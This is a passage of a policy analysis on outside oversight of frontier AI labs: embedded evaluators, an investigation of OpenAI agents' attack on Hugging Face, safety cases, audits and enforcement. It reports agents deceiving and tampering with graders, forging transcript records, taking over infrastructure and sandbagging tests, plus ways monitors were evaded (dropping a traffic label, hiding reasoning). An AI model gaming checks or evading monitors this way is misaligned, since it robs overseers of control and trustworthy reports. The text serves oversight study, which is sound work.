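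The study calls SB 53 a critical first step and says California still has to build up the network of people and organisations that can evaluate models, ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. The Hugging Face break-in might not have counted as a critical safety incident, so the need for better incident reports is clear. But developers' duties had been in force for only about ten months, so it is too early to say how well officials can use the information they receive.

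The study's list of contributors shows how few people do this work. One writer has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the summaries of internal risks. Another has joined Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI. The state now has someone who should understand the summaries, but it competes for such people with the companies it oversees.

### Evaluators with a desk

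Embedded assessments could ease both problems that Kwon and Casper describe. Independent evaluators would work in the developer's offices, with employee-like access to its systems, staff and documents. They could ask about a model that officials have never heard of and notice when it changes. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research centre GovAI, sets out how this could work.

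METR did the first such assessment in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal agents. The system selected what to monitor partly by a label that marked traffic as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. An agent could remove the label and largely escape monitoring by changing one setting. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. The monitors also missed helper agents launched by other agents, a gap Anthropic fixed within 24 hours of hearing about it. Simple tricks reliably fooled the monitors, even when METR had warned them of the attack.

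Charnock and colleagues want embedded evaluators to start by checking whether the monitors on internal agents cover the activity that matters, recognise harmful behaviour, and alert a reviewer in time to stop it. Monitoring with high overall coverage can still miss important activity. OpenAI had reported that less than 0.1 per cent of its internal traffic went unmonitored, but the monitors that read models' reasoning were not running on the security tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

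Evaluators would also examine agents' permissions and the barriers around them. They could instruct a capable model to break out of its sandbox, the closed environment it works in, and see whether anyone noticed. They could also check whether an agent can obtain passwords, data or computing power that its task doesn't require. Anthropic says it sandboxes only some of its internal agents, so an evaluator might ask why it doesn't sandbox the others. Charnock and colleagues know of no embedded assessment that has tested these controls.

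The last of the three areas is alignment, or whether models behave as their developers intend. Evaluators would examine versions of a model saved during training and judge whether today's techniques will still work on models three, six and twelve months from now. They could also inspect a sample of the tasks used in training to see whether cheating earns a reward.

Charnock and colleagues think all of this work should be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Where that isn't yet possible, they say evaluators could visit regularly and after a serious incident, but they regard this as a stopgap because the findings quickly go out of date.

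Amodei said that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators and promised them ongoing access, desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of its internal risk teams. Altman then promised independent evaluators employee-like access at OpenAI. Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella expressed general support for the idea without committing their companies to anything.

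The work known to have begun is more modest than the promises. OpenAI's November programme brought in four outside organisations, but according to Von Arx, none of them could read the company's internal messages. An ordinary employee presumably can. METR's work at Anthropic was a single pilot by one person.

### Six days at OpenAI

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the fullest account so far of what outsiders can learn inside a frontier developer. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research. They went to OpenAI on 29 July to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, planning to stay two days.

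The investigators first worked with about 285 transcripts, which record an agent's actions and reasoning. OpenAI had selected these by searching for signs of the intrusion, so the set could be missing agents that had discussed the attack without leaving those signs. The investigators noted this limitation in a draft. OpenAI invited them back twice and eventually supplied a broader set, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board where the attack was organised. By the end, the investigators had spent six days on site, reviewed about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, and spoken in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

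They learned things the victim could hardly have discovered. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* had earlier described the agents' goal as stealing the answers to their test, but the transcripts pointed to a different motive. Many agents had impossible tasks because the flaws they were supposed to exploit were not exploitable. They soon worked out how to generate the secret codes that counted as proof of success, but they wrongly believed that an automated grader would read their transcripts and reject any code obtained by cheating. They therefore looked for ways to deceive or tamper with the grader. About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the grader worked.

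How to prevent a repetition depends on what the agents want. If they want the answers, the company can hide the answers better, but if they want to mislead whoever checks their work, the company has to worry about every other check they face.

Wijk and colleagues also found that in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, agents had made the record show one command while a different one ran. All the cases they found were small experiments, but they could not rule out having missed more skilful forgeries. Charnock and colleagues cite an estimate that around a tenth of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts.

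The investigators also had too much material to read themselves. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the fragments of words that models process. If the average was three million tokens, or about 2.25 million words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 150 hours for each transcript. All 1,300 would take about 195,000 hours, nearly a century of full-time work. The investigators therefore delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which they found were often unreliable. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 in free credit from OpenAI. Sol had taken part in the attack, so they were examining the evidence with one of the models under investigation.

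OpenAI's terms excluded several questions a regulator would want answered. The investigators were not to assess whether its safeguards had worked, how the behaviour had arisen in training, or whether the planned repairs would be enough. The terms also excluded the agents' takeover of part of OpenAI's own infrastructure. The investigators could not query the internal model most responsible for the attack, which OpenAI said it had also made inaccessible to its own researchers.

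The seven design questions in Charnock and colleagues show how far the inquiry was from the arrangement they recommend:

| Question | Recommendation | The inquiry at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| **What may evaluators examine?** | At least agent monitoring, agent permissions and security, and alignment | Seven agreed questions about one incident |
| **How do they gather information?** | Through systems, staff and documents, with access equal to comparable employees | Supplied data and interviews; no direct access to infrastructure data |
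| **How long do they stay?** | Continuously | Six days |
| **When do they work?** | All year, with extra investigations after serious incidents | After the incident, by agreement with OpenAI |
| **What terms apply?** | Access, security, independence and legal protection, all agreed in advance | Scope and publication terms agreed at the outset |
| **What do they publish?** | A detailed report every quarter, with narrow redactions | One detailed report; OpenAI could redact almost any non-public information |
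| **Who hears serious concerns?** | A senior safety employee, then the board or another oversight body | OpenAI; its planned repairs were out of scope |

A one-off investigation during a crisis could not have met all of these standards. The investigation is still good evidence that outsiders with access can correct the public account of an incident, but it is weaker evidence that they could prevent one, because the investigators already knew what had happened and roughly where to look.

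### Could an evaluator recognise a dangerous model?

Access seems most useful for testing a company's controls. An evaluator can send an agent's traffic past a monitor and see whether the monitor responds. METR found serious flaws at Anthropic this way in three weeks, without having to determine whether any model would try to exploit them.

Judging the model itself is harder, even for people with complete access. Charnock and colleagues describe an Anthropic model called Hacker-Opus that was strongly inclined to seek rewards. It was very willing to join a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack, but Anthropic's automated alignment tests did not detect severe misalignment. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, when told to, could deliberately underperform in tests without alerting even monitors designed to catch this. The finding doesn't show that Astra would do so unprompted, but an evaluator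 could no longer treat a poor test score as proof that a model lacks an ability.

Embedded evaluators could compare versions of a model saved during training and see how its behaviour changed. This would be an important advantage over customers and anyone else who sees only the finished model. During the training of OpenAI's o3, the share of cases in which the model mentioned that it might be undergoing a test rose from 2 per cent to over 20 per cent. Deceptive behaviour can also become more common during training and then disappear from view, because the model has learned to leave its reasoning unstated or phrase it innocently.

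Inspectors could probably tell more reliably whether a company's controls work than whether its model would be safe without them. That knowledge would still be very useful, because a company can repair a broken monitor without first determining the model's goals. But the controls matter most for the most capable models, which are also the most likely to evade them.

### Safety cases and staged reviews

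Before staff start using a model, its developer could be required to make a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model is safe enough for internal use. Suppose a company claims that a coding agent can't secretly copy the model's weights to an outside computer. The agent would need to take five suspicious steps, and a monitor has an 80 per cent chance of catching each one. If the chances are independent, the agent's chance of getting through unnoticed is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,100.

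The argument depends on its assumptions being true. METR found that monitors caught 80 per cent of bad behaviour on average when they could read an agent's reasoning, but 52 per cent when they couldn't. If the agent can do the job without writing its reasoning down, its chance of completing all five steps undetected rises to 0.48⁵, or about 1 in 39. If it can also escape monitoring by changing a label, as METR found at Anthropic, all five steps might go unseen. A safety case therefore needs critics with enough access to find any false assumptions.

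OpenAI's staged reviews have some of the same features. Its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 requires adequate safeguards before the company deploys a model that reaches the "High" level of dangerous capability. At the "Critical" level, it requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to deploy the model, so this rule would still apply if the company stopped selling. OpenAI has since added an alignment evaluation before staff may use models like Astra, which is when a company without customers would need one.

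The reviewers, however, are insiders. A group of OpenAI leaders examines one report on what the model can do and another on its safeguards, then makes a recommendation. Senior management can reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision, but none of these people needs to convince anyone outside the company.

Outsiders would also see less of the process if the launches stopped. OpenAI promised in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* to publish its findings "with each frontier model release", so a model kept inside the company would not trigger publication. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in May 2026 to meet California's and the EU's rules, covers released models. It covers internal ones only "in some cases", for the risk that a model evades oversight. That does not seem to include an employee using an obedient internal model to plan a cyberattack.

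### Audits and the White House accord

Outside auditors usually check whether a company does what it said it would, as Illinois's auditors will from 2028. A yearly audit might confirm that a company runs monitors as promised, but it is less likely to reveal that changing a label switches them off, since neither the company nor its auditor would know to check for that.

The Associated Press (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI had signed the White House accord of 29 September. The accord calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. Because it concerns how companies run themselves, it could matter even to a company that released nothing. But it is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so a company could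 stop cooperating with the auditor without breaking the law.

### A waiting period before staff use the model

Some governments and companies already delay public releases to allow more testing. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a blog post on AI policy, warns against this unless the company also delays development and internal use. It gives the example of Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had voluntarily kept from the public for four months when the post was written. If staff can use a model during the delay, the company continues to benefit from it while the public has no access.

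Delaying release would have no effect on a developer without customers, so any waiting period would have to come before internal use. That wait would give evaluators time to test a model while few people depended on it, and to find faults before it wrote any of its successor's code. It would also create a deadline for a safety case at a company with no launch dates.

A waiting period would not make the tests safe. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in a security test, and OpenAI's agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. A rule that only kept models away from ordinary staff would not have prevented either. To prevent such accidents, a company would need to secure its training and testing environments before the waiting period began.

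### What could replace each lost signal

No single substitute would do everything that a release does now. The pairings below are a judgement based on the evidence so far:

| Lost signal | Best substitute | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| **Customers' complaints** | Monitoring of internal use, checked by embedded evaluators | Faults that appear only with people unlike the company's staff |
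| **Independent researchers' tests** | Embedded evaluators with access to models and training records | Large numbers of testers who need nobody's permission |
| **Rivals' comparisons** | The same tests, run by evaluators at several companies | A public measure of who is ahead |
| **System cards at launch** | Public reports every quarter | Readers' ability to try the model themselves |
| **Investors' questions** | Required accounts of spending and computing power | Investors' power to refuse money |
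| **Press coverage of public failures** | Incident reports and protected whistleblowers | Failures that neither the company nor its staff report |
| **Customers who leave** | Fines or orders to stop using a model | A penalty that no official has to decide to impose |

Evaluators would see some things that customers never do, such as a model's training history and monitoring records. They would be much worse at finding problems that appear only when many different kinds of people use a model. Five evaluators couldn't match the variety of people who talk to ChatGPT in an hour, though this matters less if those people never use the model being evaluated.

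A team working at several companies could also help Anthropic keep its promise to delay while it has a clear lead. The team could tell each developer whether any rival was close without revealing how the rival's model worked. The companies would have to trust the team with their most valuable secrets, and even a yes-or-no answer might influence how hard they race.

### Who can send the evaluators home

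METR accepts free credit to run models but does not take payment for assessments like the one at OpenAI, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest. However, METR still needs companies to invite it in. Wijk and colleagues admit that while drafting their report, they were conscious that it might discourage companies from inviting investigators after future incidents. They say this affected some of their judgement calls about drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. A less scrupulous evaluator might not have disclosed that influence.

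Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators avoid significant commercial ties to the developer and any payment that depends on their findings. They also discuss rotating staff and making evaluators wait before taking a job at a developer they assessed or at one of its competitors. These measures reduce the temptation to go easy on a developer, but they don't stop the developer from ending the arrangement.

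At present, a developer that dismissed its evaluators after a bad report would have to explain itself to customers and investors. A self-financing developer would face pressure mainly from its own employees and from politicians. It could easily afford evaluators, so their cost matters less than its freedom to dismiss them. An agency could choose the evaluators and charge the developer. The developer could not then replace them, but they would depend on an agency that might itself come under political pressure.

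### What the public would read

OpenAI let the investigators describe the scope and terms of their work, but it could remove any other non-public information from their report. The investigators say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it, but readers cannot check this. Citing intellectual property, OpenAI also limited the public report to thirty direct excerpts from its models' reasoning, while the private version had more than a hundred.

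A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* blamed OpenAI for "extremely restrictive terms". The commenter wanted companies to give investigators the kind of access and editorial independence that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates American plane crashes, or legislators to require this after serious incidents. That seems a fair demand for future inquiries, but the restrictions in this case did not prevent a long and embarrassing account of what OpenAI's agents had done.

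Amodei has proposed narrower limits for Anthropic. The company could remove information that is sensitive for security or commercial reasons, legally privileged, or confidential to a third party, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable. The commercial exception could grow if Anthropic stopped selling its models, because a company whose whole advantage came from one internal model might regard almost any fact about it as a trade secret. It is therefore important for evaluators to keep editorial control and state whether a redaction affects their conclusions, as Charnock and colleagues recommend.

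Some agreements might also include an exit clause that lets a developer block publication of the findings and reveal only that an assessment took place. This could persuade a nervous company to take part. But the announcement might reassure the public even if the evaluators had found something alarming.

### Punishing a company with nothing to sell

A sales ban would not affect a developer that had already stopped selling, and the fines in current law are small compared with the cost of frontier research. Regulators would need some power over the company's internal activities, such as the authority to order it to stop training or using a particular model. Courts could enforce the order with fines that grew each day, or with personal penalties for executives who ignored it.

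Suppliers are another source of pressure, because even a company without customers has to buy chips and electricity. A government could restrict new chip deliveries to a developer that refused inspection. That would hurt a company in a close race, but only slowly, since the chips already installed would keep running. Cutting off the electricity would work at once, but it might also shut down the monitors or unrelated services in the same data centre.

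An order to stop using a model would also be hard to enforce from outside. Staff could keep using it under another name, and its electricity use would look much like that of any other model. Embedded evaluators could check the access records to see whether the model was still running. Charnock and colleagues suggest that such evaluators might one day verify limits on computing power or on the use of AI to speed up AI research.

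For this to work, evaluators need a way to tell the government what they find. Charnock and colleagues recommend that serious concerns go first to a senior safety employee and then to the board or another oversight body. If neither acts, they want evaluators to be able to write to a government agency, but they expect this to be hard to arrange while assessments remain voluntary.
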